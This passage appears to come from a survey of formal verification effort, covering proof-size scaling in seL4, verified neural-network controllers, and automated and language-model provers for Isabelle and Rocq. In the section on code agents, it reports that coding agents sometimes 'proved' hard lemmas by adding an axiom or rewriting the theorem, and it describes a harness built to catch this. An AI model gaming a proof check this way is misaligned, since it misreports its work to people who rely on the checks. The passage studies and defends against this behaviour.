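proof size ≈ a × (statement size)² + lower-order terms.

If the squared term dominates, a statement twice as large needs a proof four times as long. The fit's R² ranged from 0.69 for JinjaThreads, a formalisation of a dialect of Java, to 0.94 for the invariants of seL4's abstract specification.

The coefficient a varies too much between projects for a manager to use one project's value in another. In a verified SAT solver project (SAT solvers are programs that solve logical puzzles), statements involve at most about 120 definitions, yet the longest proofs run to about 20,000 lines. Among seL4's abstract invariants, statements are up to ten times as large, but the longest proofs are only about 30,000 lines.

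Lemmas often mention details that their proofs never use, so when the researchers measured statements, they left out every definition that did not appear in the proof. In most cases the correlation is much weaker without this correction. But the correction requires a finished proof, which someone making an estimate does not have. The researchers argue, plausibly, that an experienced engineer could leave out the irrelevant details beforehand, but they didn't test this.

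Jasmin Blanchette and colleagues later tried the same fit on about 200 articles in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. R² was above 0.7 for only about 50 of them. Software verification was the most common subject among these, so the pattern may hold for software even though it doesn't hold for formal proofs in general.

The 2017 overview combines the studies to infer that if proof size grows with the square of specification size, and effort grows in proportion to proof size, then effort should grow with the square of specification size. It cautions that the studies measured different things, from the specification of a system call to the statement of a single lemma, and that it is unclear whether these sizes grow together. It also notes that the studies covered only the first development of a proof, not its maintenance, and used finished specifications, although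 in practice people revise the specification while they prove.

### Why lines of proof per line of code mislead

Papers about new verification tools often compare systems by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. Heiser criticizes one such comparison from a peer-reviewed paper, which gives seL4 a ratio of 20:1 and newer systems ratios as low as 5:1. Readers would conclude from it that the effort needed for verification has fallen severalfold.

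Heiser's counterexample is a function that sorts a list of integers. A weak specification requires only that the output have the same length as the input and be in increasing order. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets that specification. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input still allows the function to turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A complete specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each specification needs a longer proof than the one before, while the code stays the same, so the ratio of proof to code rises as the guarantee gets better.

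Heiser collected the specification sizes for the systems in the paper. The table lists them in thousands of lines. Its last column divides proof size by the square of specification size, following the result of Matichuk and colleagues.

| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
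| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Automated prover | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system A | Automated prover | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Unnamed system B | Automated prover | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

seL4 is the most laborious system in the table by the usual ratio, but it needed the least proof of the three interactive projects by the measure in the last column. Two of the three systems that used automated provers still did much better on that measure. Heiser estimates their advantage at about a factor of five if one accepts the fitted curves, but does not claim that the curves are good predictors.

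The sorting example is enough to make a convincing argument against the simple ratio. The case for squaring the specification's size is weaker. Matichuk and colleagues compared lemmas within a project, not whole systems, and they counted definitions, not lines. Their coefficients also varied widely between projects, so even if every system follows a quadratic curve, there is no reason to expect the same one. Heiser also has an obvious interest in a measure that makes seL4 look good. It is safer to conclude that neither column measures efficiency. None of the columns records hours, and a line of annotation for an automated prover may take much more or much less time to write than a line of Isabelle.

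If proof effort does grow with the square of specification size, splitting a specification of size S into k equal, independent parts reduces the effort from S² to k × (S/k)², or S²/k, so four parts would take a quarter of the effort. Heiser warns that this is a great oversimplification, because someone also has to specify the parts separately and prove that they work together. Splitting would hardly help with seL4, because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else, which is also why so much of the effort went into global invariants. Klein expected application programs to be easier to divide.

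### Cyber-physical systems

The records for cyber-physical systems are of a different kind. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Bellerophon*, describe the tactic language of KeYmaera X and give the sizes of four proofs about ground robots:

| Theorem | Uses of axioms | Lines of tactics | Uses per line | Conceptual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation safety | 173,989 | 15 | 11,600 | 108 |
| Static safety | 30,355 | 12 | 2,530 | 71 |
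| Passive-friendly safety | 68,620 | 45 | 1,520 | 140 |
| Pass-intersection liveness | 61,878 | 234 | 264 | 440 |

For static safety, 12 lines of tactics produced more than 30,000 applications of dL's axioms, too many to do by hand. Tactics save a lot of clerical work, but the amount varies greatly between theorems. The liveness theorem, which requires the robot to get through the intersection eventually, needed about 20 times as many lines as static safety for only twice as many axiom applications.

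A short script can also take a long time to write. In KeYmaera X, the user gives a loop invariant as an argument to a tactic, so the formula that makes the proof possible may take up only part of one line. The car's invariant in the previous section, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), takes seconds to type, but a line count doesn't measure the time somebody spent working it out.

A yearly competition for tools that verify hybrid systems gives some idea of how often these tools still need human help. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025), KeYmaera X attempted the same problems in three modes. In automatic mode it received only the model and the specification, and in hinted mode it also received known design properties, such as invariants. In scripted mode, people could write out the proof as tactics.

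| Problems | Total | Automatic | Hinted | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small examples of varied designs | 61 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 59 | 96 | 107 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Case studies | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 213 | 116 | 156 | 178 |

KeYmaera X proved 54% of the problems without help and 84% with scripts. The kind of help that mattered depended on the problem. For nonlinear differential equations, hints raised the number of solved problems by 37 and scripts by only 11 more, which fits the previous section's account of invariants as the main obstacle. Results from another tool, HHLPy, also fit that account. Its users must supply the invariants, and it verified 103 of the 141 problems. For most of the others, its developers had not found a suitable invariant.

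Hints led to solutions for only two more of the small examples, while scripts added another eight. The one example left unsolved even with a script was a claim about progress, the same general kind of claim that needed by far the longest script in the robot study. The eight case studies cover train control, aircraft collision avoidance and robots. Two of them needed scripts, and Mitsch and colleagues describe those two as arithmetically more complex. So a tool that only supplied invariants would leave some work for people even on these well-studied systems.

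The results probably overstate somewhat how well automation works. Many of the small examples come from tutorials for the KeYmaera family of tools, and the case studies and differential equations have stayed the same since 2019 and 2020, so developers had years to adapt their tools to them. However, each attempt was limited to 60 seconds, or 300 for a case study, while a real project could run the tools overnight.

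The competition results can't show how much human time went into the hints and scripts. KeYmaera X took an average of 7.5 seconds to check each scripted case study, and that result would be the same whether a script took an afternoon or several months to write.

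## Proofs about systems with learned components

Suppose a neural network replaces the braking controller of the car that must stop before an obstacle. It reads the remaining distance and the speed, and decides whether to accelerate or brake. The physics and the safety claim stay the same, but an expert can no longer find the proof by asking why the controller works. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers choose the layout, but training sets the weights. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues write in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that the result has no "semantically meaningful decomposition". The expert therefore has no meaningful parts to state lemmas about. Retraining also changes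 the weights, so the expert has to redo any proof that depends on their values.

For many tasks, nobody can write the specification either. "The car stops before m" is a formula about numbers, but a camera produces a grid of pixel values, and there is no known formula for which grids show a pedestrian. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes specifying what a network should do as often impractical, "if not impossible", and notes that research has concentrated on local robustness instead. A network is locally robust around a photo if no small change to the pixels changes its answer. This property is easy to write as a formula, but a network can satisfy it while mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, as long as it makes the same mistake when the pixels change slightly.

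Researchers have looked for theorems that still hold after a network is retrained. An expert can prove that the training software is correct, or prove that certain limits on the network keep the system safe and have the system enforce them as it runs. An expert can also prove that every network meeting a certain condition is safe, then use an automated tool to check whether each retrained network meets it.

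### Proving the training software

Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each step. If the software computes the gradient wrongly, the network may just learn poorly, and noisy data or an unsuitable design could equally be the cause. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used Lean to rule out such errors in Certigrad, a training system.

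Their introductory example is the function log(1 + eˣ), whose derivative a programmer has coded as 1/(1 + eˣ). A test at x = 0 would pass, because the correct answer there is also ½. In Lean, the proof stops at the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false, and its right-hand side is the code the programmer should have written.

Certigrad handles networks that make random choices as they run, so it can only estimate the gradient from samples. Its main theorem is that the estimates are right on average:

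E[computed gradient] = gradient of E[loss],

where E is the average over the random choices. The expert proves this once, for every network that meets certain conditions, such as that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. For each new network, a tactic tries to prove the conditions automatically. Selsam and colleagues used it on a small model trained on images of handwritten digits. The model learned as well as the same model in TensorFlow, a standard training system, and took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

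The proof exposed two bugs in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse, and several conditions missing from the specification. Selsam and colleagues don't report hours, but they say the method increased their workload "substantially" while making the work less mentally demanding.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, whereas Certigrad runs on rounded ones and uses an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. The proof also depends on mathematical facts that the team assumed as axioms instead of proving, and one careless axiom would invalidate the guarantee. For example, if x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and any statement could be proved. The largest omission is the behavior of the trained network, which can still drive into an obstacle even if it was trained with perfect gradients.

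*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Lean system, narrows the first of these gaps. It proves the standard gradient algorithm correct for any network built from operations whose derivatives satisfy the theorem's conditions. It also defines rounded 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, so that proofs can take rounding into account. But one stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds when run with this definition, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. Fast training still needs GPU code that the proofs do not cover.

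Some other proofs are about neural networks in general rather than a particular system. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) contains an Isabelle proof of the universal approximation theorem. By this theorem, networks of a certain kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem doesn't cover whether training will find a good approximation.

### Enforcing a proved envelope

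The car proof in dL already covers many controllers, because the program allows braking at any time and accelerating whenever the test χ holds. Such a set of permitted actions is called a control envelope. If something keeps the network inside the envelope, the same proof applies and nobody has to inspect the weights.

ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, generates the necessary check. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes the starting point, a dL formula saying that some run of the verified program leads from the old values to the observed new ones. For the car's controller, with a⁺ as the acceleration the network has chosen, the formula is

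⟨(?χ ; a := A) ∪ a := −b⟩ a = a⁺.

The axioms of dL then remove the program symbols, much as they did in the safety proof. A choice becomes "or" and a test becomes "and", which leaves

(χ ∧ a⁺ = A) ∨ a⁺ = −b.

The car can evaluate this formula, called the monitor, each time the network makes a decision. In the earlier example, where the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 50 m from the obstacle, the monitor rejects a choice to accelerate and the car brakes instead.

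The expert's work here is the original dL proof, including its invariant. A tool generates the monitor automatically, and a new network needs no new proof. Safety does not depend on the network's size.

The guarantee depends on the physical model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that every model deviates from the real world. A second monitor can therefore compare the measured motion with what the equations allow. If the car decelerates by less than b on a wet road, this monitor detects the mismatch, but possibly only once the car is braking and has too little room left to stop. A monitor also needs accurate measurements, although the 2018 work extends the method to uncertain ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which a car's computer does not provide. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, which addresses this by producing executable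 controllers from dL proofs, with Isabelle proofs about their interval arithmetic.

The same idea can keep a network safe while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, which is dangerous if an action can cause a crash. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, let the learner explore only actions inside a proved envelope. When the monitor detects that reality no longer matches the model, the learner suspends its usual goal and tries to return to a situation the model covers. They proved that this method preserves the safety guarantee, and in tests on a simple cruise-control model it kept the performance benefits of learning.

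According to the talk *Safe reinforcement learning via formal methods*, the proof carries over "as long as observed reality comports with the model". When reality departs from the model, the learner has a sensible strategy but no proof of safety. Even when the model holds, the safety theorem doesn't guarantee that the car makes progress. A badly trained network that keeps trying to accelerate at the wrong moment will be overruled much of the time.

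### Checking each network against the envelope

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) check all of a network's decisions in advance, whereas a monitor catches bad ones one at a time during operation. An expert proves an envelope safe in dL, and ModelPlex turns it into a monitor formula. A solver then searches for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's decision violates the formula. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the network and its physical environment together are safe for an unlimited time.

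For the car, with the same numbers as before and d for the remaining distance, the solver looks for values with v ≥ 0 such that

- v² ≤ 10d, so the car can still stop
- the network chooses to accelerate
- 10d < v² + 7v + 3.5, so accelerating is unsafe

Retraining the network means running this search again, but the dL proof stays as it is.

ReLUs make the search hard. For example, a network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and output the sum of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each neuron is at most 1, so a tool that bounds them separately gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The output is actually |x|, which never exceeds 1. To prove this, the tool has to treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases, in each of which one neuron is zero. In the worst case, every additional ReLU doubles the number of cases.

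The squared terms are a further problem because most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues replace each nonlinear condition with linear approximations, run an ordinary verifier, and then check every apparent violation exactly. The exact check is feasible because the network is a linear function within each case, so the solver only has to handle the network's few inputs rather than its hundreds of neurons.

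The main test was an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system uses a different network for each previous advisory, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, or 270 ReLUs in total. The envelope and invariant came from an earlier dL proof by other researchers. Rewriting the resulting conditions naively could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but the new method needed about 19,000.

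Two of the eight networks passed verification, which took 21 and 17 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the system advised the pilot to climb and the network then reversed that advice, leading to a near collision six seconds later. The tool took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list all the unsafe regions of each unsafe network. One network had 49,428 of them. Engineers could use such a list to retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

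Even the two successes ignore the advisory "clear of conflict" and assume that the other aircraft flies level. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend, they found unsafe cases for both of these networks too.

A test on a simulated airship by Teuber and colleagues shows why engineers might want a proof. The controller performed very well on average, and only verification revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail.

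### Joining the two proofs

Teuber and colleagues had a dL proof in KeYmaera X and a result from a network verifier, and as Daggitt and colleagues note, only a pen-and-paper argument connected the two. Daggitt and colleagues' own tool, Vehicle, makes the connection inside a proof assistant. The overall argument has two parts:

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. (ψ(f) → Φ(f)).

Here N is the network, ψ is a condition on its inputs and outputs, and Φ(f) is the statement that the whole system is safe with controller f. An automated verifier proves that N satisfies ψ. A person proves that Φ(f) holds for every function f that satisfies ψ, so this proof does not involve the network's weights.

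Vehicle translates ψ into a form that Rocq, Isabelle, Agda or Imandra can use. Its largest example is a device that gives a patient doses of an antibiotic. The system is safe if the drug's concentration never exceeds a limit, and ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose stay within that limit. The argument goes dose by dose and assumes doses are far enough apart for the earlier ones to be wearing off. The proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq.

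This ψ shows how little a safety specification may require, because a network that never gives the patient any antibiotic satisfies it.

The verifier's result enters Rocq as an axiom, so Rocq's kernel does not check it. Some verifiers can produce a proof for another program to check, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker built into one of them, Marabou, is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids rounding and has a verified core. Daggitt and colleagues have not yet connected such a checker to Vehicle.

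George and colleagues go further towards bringing the network itself into the proof assistant, but get weaker results. On 30 robustness problems about handwritten digits, their Lean checker confirmed 6, while an outside verifier settled 13. The checker ran on floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't reason about without further assumptions, so those 6 results are weaker than ordinary Lean theorems.

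### How large the networks are

| Source | Network | Property | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | 64 inputs, 10 outputs, no hidden layers | Small changes do not alter the label | Near each of 318 test images |
| Daggitt and colleagues | 192 hidden neurons | No overdose | All permitted patient data |
| Teuber and colleagues | 270 hidden neurons | No near collision | All level-flight states in the stated range |

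These are tiny networks. The aircraft networks have roughly 11,000 weights each, while large language models have billions.

Much larger networks appear in the yearly competition for automated network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list test networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest classifies photos, and its specifications concern changes to selected images, affecting anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values. A proof of such a property covers only images close to one photo, whereas the aircraft check covered every state in its range. Teuber and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that some local robustness tools handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. For properties of a network's whole input space, they considered 270 ReLUs to be at the frontier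 in 2024.

The competition includes large networks because they are difficult, so their inclusion does not mean that the tools can verify them. One competing team contributed two vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image systems, and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They have at most 76,000 parameters and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The specification allows each pixel value to change by 1/255. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

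### What limits verified machine learning

The evidence suggests that whether proof labour is the main obstacle to verified machine learning depends on what the network does. If it were the main obstacle, automating the proofs would make verified machine learning common.

Small controllers need only modest proof labour once somebody has proved an envelope. At the seL4 team's rate of about 300 finished lines a week, the 1,200 lines for the antibiotic device would take a month, although that rate may not carry over to a proof full of calculus. Checking another network then takes only computer time. Teuber and colleagues say that further case studies are limited mainly by a shortage of safe networks, and six failures out of eight support this. Better training may help. Daggitt and colleagues trained their network to satisfy its specification, and it passed.

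Proof labour matters more for a new kind of machine, because checking a network requires an envelope and one may not exist yet. The aircraft study used an envelope and invariant from earlier work. An automated prover that found such invariants would extend this method to more systems, but the solvers' limits would still restrict its use on larger networks.

For systems that use cameras, the first problem is the lack of a specification. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls for safety specifications designed for vision systems. One workaround in the competition uses a second neural network that takes a distance and four other numbers and generates a road image. The verifier then checks that the network under test gives an approximately correct estimate of that distance. This puts "shows a car 20 metres ahead" into a form a solver can handle, but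 the result covers only images that the second network can generate, and nobody has proved that those match real camera images.

Eliminating the human effort of writing proofs would not supply the missing formula, and even with one, the solver would still have to analyze a large vision network. Proposals to certify advanced AI by proof face both problems on a larger scale.

Runtime monitors avoid the size limit but still depend on object recognition. The car's monitor needs m, the position of the obstacle, as an input. If a camera network supplies m and fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will approve the decision to accelerate.

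## Tests of automated provers and language models on software proofs

Researchers test machine provers on verified projects such as seL4 and CompCert by deleting the human proof of a lemma, keeping the statement, and checking whether the machine can find a new proof. In 2019 a learned system proved about one lemma in eight on a test of this kind. In 2026 a language model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of a library for reasoning about concurrent programs. These success rates overstate the labour saved, because people had already chosen and stated the lemmas, and any lemmas a prover misses tend to be those with the longest proofs.

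### Hammers

A hammer lets a proof assistant call on automated provers. Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, works in three steps:

1. It ranks the facts already proved in the project by how relevant they look to the current goal, and keeps the best ones. A large project has tens of thousands of facts, too many to pass on.
2. It translates the goal and the chosen facts into the simpler languages of outside provers, such as the SMT solver Z3, and runs several of them.
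3. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild the proof from Isabelle's own tactics.

Isabelle's kernel checks the rebuilt proof, so a bug in an outside prover can't get a false lemma accepted.

Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of about 2,790 seL4 theorems in a test by He, Li and colleagues (2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*), while Isabelle's simpler automatic tactics proved 5.9%. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*) report that Rocq's hammer proves roughly 40% of Rocq's standard library. They consider hammers poorly suited to proofs about concurrent programs that share memory, because the logic of those proofs doesn't translate well into a form that the external provers accept.

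### Tactic prediction and tree search

A hammer either finishes the goal or returns nothing, while a learned prover can build a proof one tactic at a time. Researchers replay human proofs in the proof assistant and record each tactic with the goals that were open before it, so a five-step proof gives five training examples. They train a model to predict the tactic from the goals.

For a new lemma, the model generates several tactics and the proof assistant tries each one. A tactic that works produces a new set of goals, and the model then generates tactics for those. The attempts form a tree, and any branch that reaches a state with no open goals is a proof. For the theorem n + 0 = n from the first section, `reflexivity` fails and its branch ends, while `induction` produces two goals and the search continues from there.

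Ten suggestions per step would give 100,000 sequences of five tactics, so provers extend the most promising states first. He and colleagues score a state reached by L tactics as

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L,

where each p is the probability the model gave to that tactic. The logarithms are never positive, so without the division by L, the search would favour short branches even when a lemma needs a long proof.

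Kan and colleagues list results for Rocq systems, including these:

| System | Method | Theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic (2019) | Trained tactic predictor | 13,137 from many projects | 12.2% |
| Proverbot9001 (2020) | Trained tactic predictor | 501 from CompCert | 19.4% |
| PALM (2024) | Language model writes a proof, fixed rules repair it | 10,842 from many projects | 40.4% |
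| COPRA (2024) | Language model suggests tactics and backtracks | 118 from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango (2025) | Language model suggests tactics after looking up similar proofs | 10,396 from many projects | 32.0% |

Ranking the systems by the last column would be a mistake. PALM's score in that column is twice Proverbot9001's, but *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proverbot9001 proved 28% and PALM 12% of the same 200 lemmas about C programs.

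### Language models with symbolic repair

In Selene, an early test of language models on seL4, GPT-4 had to write whole proofs. GPT-4 proved 27.06% of 340 theorems on average. He et al. point out that these were relatively easy theorems, with human proofs of one to five lines.

Language models often fail because they cite facts that don't exist. He et al. gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem with a three-line human proof, about swapping two entries in seL4's records of access rights. Both models identified the project and chose some relevant tactics, but they misused the main one or cited invented lemmas such as `hoare_seq_ext`. Several rounds of feedback from Isabelle didn't help.

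He and colleagues therefore combined a language model with conventional programs that correct and filter its suggestions. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on 181,887 pairs of goals and tactics from other seL4 theorems. During the tree search, it makes 128 suggestions for each state, and the other programs do the following:

- If a suggestion cites a fact that doesn't exist, a repair program substitutes existing facts with similar names.
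- If the tactic doesn't work on the goal, the repair program keeps the facts it cites and tries them with common tactics.
- Counterexample finders look for values that make a goal false. The search drops such goals, along with duplicates.
- If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries the 16 most promising states.

The filters can save a lot of work. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model produced 8,445 suggestions. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples.

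The full system proved 2,167 theorems, a success rate of 77.6%. (The paper's analysis of failures counts 692 unproved theorems, which would make the rate 75.8%.) In a smaller comparison on 200 theorems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek V3.2 proved 5.5% on its own. Adding tree search raised this to 12.5%, looking up similar proofs and relevant facts raised it to 33%, and Sledgehammer raised it to 52%. The full system, with its specially trained model, proved 70%. The language model is therefore only one of several parts that matter, but its training has a large effect. In a version of the search that didn't use Sledgehammer, Mistral-7B proved none of the theorems without the special training and 59.8% with it.

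*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, another trained model with about 7 billion parameters, which writes a whole proof and explains each step without using Isabelle along the way. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts each, and 37.12% with up to five. Apart from two subjects with only one theorem each, the success rate by subject ranged from 28% for theorems about the C code to 72% for one group of theorems about system configuration.

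Zhang and colleagues gave AutoReal the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. Without them, it proved 24 theorems in a subset of 105, down from 57. The researchers expect an engineer to supply this information in practice, but selecting a few useful facts from tens of thousands is part of the work of proving, and is a hammer's first step.

The rise across the three seL4 results (27%, 52% and 78%) is not a reliable measure of progress, because the results come from different theorems with different amounts of help. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method with GPT-4o on their own theorems, it proved only 5.6%. On the same theorems, Sledgehammer proved 40.3% and the new system proved 77.6%, which is a better measure of what the new system added.

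### Code agents

A code agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run tools, and try again after an error. The agent chooses when to look up a definition, split a goal or start over, so nobody has to design a search procedure.

Afonso and colleagues describe how their agent, ProofCoder, proved a lemma about a loop over an array. It had to show that element j is a valid 32-bit integer, given that

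- j ≤ i
- every element before i is valid
- element i is valid.

The agent first applied the second fact to j. Rocq accepted the step but left the goal j < i, which doesn't follow from j ≤ i. The agent then split the proof into the cases j < i and j = i. In the second case, it needed the third fact, but Rocq did not recognise that the fact applied because it used a defined term for "valid". The agent looked up the definition, expanded it, and finished the proof. An earlier agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases and looked up the same definition, but never expanded it and ran out of budget.

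Using the model GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder proved 120 of the 200 lemmas about C programs, while AutoRocq proved 94 with the same model. ProofCoder proved only 81 when Afonso and colleagues made it restart from the beginning after every error, so much of its success came from keeping the parts of a proof that worked.

Aria, the system built by Kan and colleagues, leaves even more to the agent. It gives Claude Code, a general programming agent, the name of a lemma and asks for a proof. The rest of the system is a harness, a program that restricts what the agent can do and checks the result:

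1. Before each edit, the harness blocks placeholders such as `Admitted`, axioms that assume the goal, and imports of additional files. It also blocks dangerous shell commands.
2. After the agent finishes its turn, Rocq checks the file. Any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds counts as a failure.
3. The harness confirms that the lemma is still there and that its statement has not changed. It also checks the proof against the project's style rules.
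4. If anything fails, the agent gets the error. For a failed proof step, this includes the line and the goal that was open there. It can then try again, up to a limit of 30 tries.

The agent keeps its conversation between tries, so it can see what has already failed.

The third check is necessary because an agent that can edit the file freely could make the file pass by deleting the lemma or proving something weaker. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that ordinary coding agents sometimes closed hard problems by adding an axiom or rewriting the theorem.

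Kan and colleagues' main test was on Iris, a Rocq library for proving properties of concurrent programs that share memory. They removed every completed proof from its four core modules, and Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 4,257 lemmas again, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. Lemmas needed 0.51 retries on average and 28 at most, which was close to the limit. The run took about 380 hours of model time. The average lemma took 5 minutes and 21 seconds, and the slowest took 4.7 hours.

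Aria also proved all 217 lemmas about Rust libraries, including libraries that let several threads share data safely. It proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a library about regular languages, while Rango had proved about one in eight of them.

These results depend on the language model as well as the harness. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, the same system proved all 40 lemmas in one file but took about seven times as long. Those proofs were short. Kan and colleagues report that the open model often failed on lemmas with proofs of more than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Opus 4.7 wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines.

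Search may still be useful alongside such agents. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 up to 50 calls per problem in a simple agent loop, and it solved 95% of 423 Lean problems that required both code and proof. A version that searched over several agents' partial work solved more of the intermediate problems and used fewer tokens. The simple loop did better on the hardest problems, where letting one agent work without interruption helped.

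### What a machine proof costs

Kan and colleagues ran Aria on a subscription and give no price per proof. Other studies give one, including *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Leang and colleagues, 2026), whose agent works in Isabelle. Several of the tests use verification conditions, the formulas that tools such as Dafny generate from annotated code.

| Source | Test | Language model | Average cost |
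|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso and colleagues | 200 lemmas about C programs | GPT-6 Sol | $0.08 per lemma |
| Afonso and colleagues | 80 lemmas about Linux kernel code | GPT-6 Sol | $0.18 per lemma |
| Yao and colleagues | 300 verification conditions, 268 proved | GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.90 per proof |
| Xu and colleagues | Harder verification conditions, 89% proved | GPT-5.5 | $3.90 per proof |
| Xu and colleagues | A sample of 50 of these, 92% proved | Claude Opus 4.8 | $10.60 per proof |

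The costs in the last three rows cover only successful proofs, so a project would also have to pay for failed attempts. The agent's design also makes a large difference. On the same sample of 50 with GPT-5.5, an Isabelle agent from Amazon cost $12.70 per proof and proved 38%, while Xu and colleagues' agent cost $4.20 per proof and proved 92%. Part of the price difference comes from how the agents reuse earlier input, because providers charge less for reused input.

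Automated proving takes time as well as money. The system built by He and colleagues ran small models on the researchers' own server, but took an average of 139 minutes per successful proof. A few very slow proofs account for much of that average, since 58.4% took less than ten minutes.

Xu and colleagues estimate that machine proofs for all of seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They multiply 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, another agent's average cost per problem across several benchmarks. This range is far too narrow because it varies only the number of goals, and the price per goal is less certain. At Yao and colleagues' price of $0.90 per goal, proving 70,000 goals would cost $63,000. Neither price includes the work of deciding what the goals should be.

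### Could the models have seen the proofs?

The proofs in seL4, Iris and reglang are public, so a language model's training data may include them. Kan and colleagues ran Aria without internet access or the project's version history. This prevents the agent from looking up the deleted proofs, but not from reproducing any that the model memorized during training.

All three research groups that tested their systems on deleted proofs compared the new proofs with the originals. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55% of AutoReal's proofs differed from the human ones. He and colleagues found that similarity to the human proof fell as proofs got longer, and that even among one- and two-line proofs only 16.7% were identical. Kan and colleagues say that Aria's proofs also differ, apart from trivial ones. These differences are good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against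 memorization in general, because a model could have memorized which lemma or case split makes a proof work and written the rest differently.

Kan and colleagues also tested Aria on 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. Aria proved them all, with at most one retry each. But the corresponding parts of the Rocq version are public, so the model may have seen the same arguments there.

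Results from He and colleagues give some idea of how much training on similar theorems helps. Their system proved 79.8% of a random sample of test theorems from the same parts of seL4 as its training theorems, and 69.8% of test theorems from three parts left out of training. The second group doesn't seem to be harder in general, since Sledgehammer proved about the same share of each (40.5% and 40.9%). The ten-point drop probably reflects the loss of similar examples in the training data. The system also proved 55% to 65% of the theorems in three Isabelle projects unrelated to seL4, although the original Mistral model might have been trained on those projects.

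Afonso and colleagues provide the best evidence that memorization isn't the main explanation. ProofCoder proved 60% of their lemmas, which generally have no published human proofs it could have memorized. The other 40% are only weak evidence against ProofCoder's ability, because nobody has established that all of those lemmas are true.

### People had already chosen the lemmas

Before Aria started, the developers of Iris had written the definitions, divided the theory into 4,257 lemmas, put them in a sensible order, and imported the files each proof would need. When Aria reached a hard lemma, the helper lemmas that made it manageable were usually already there.

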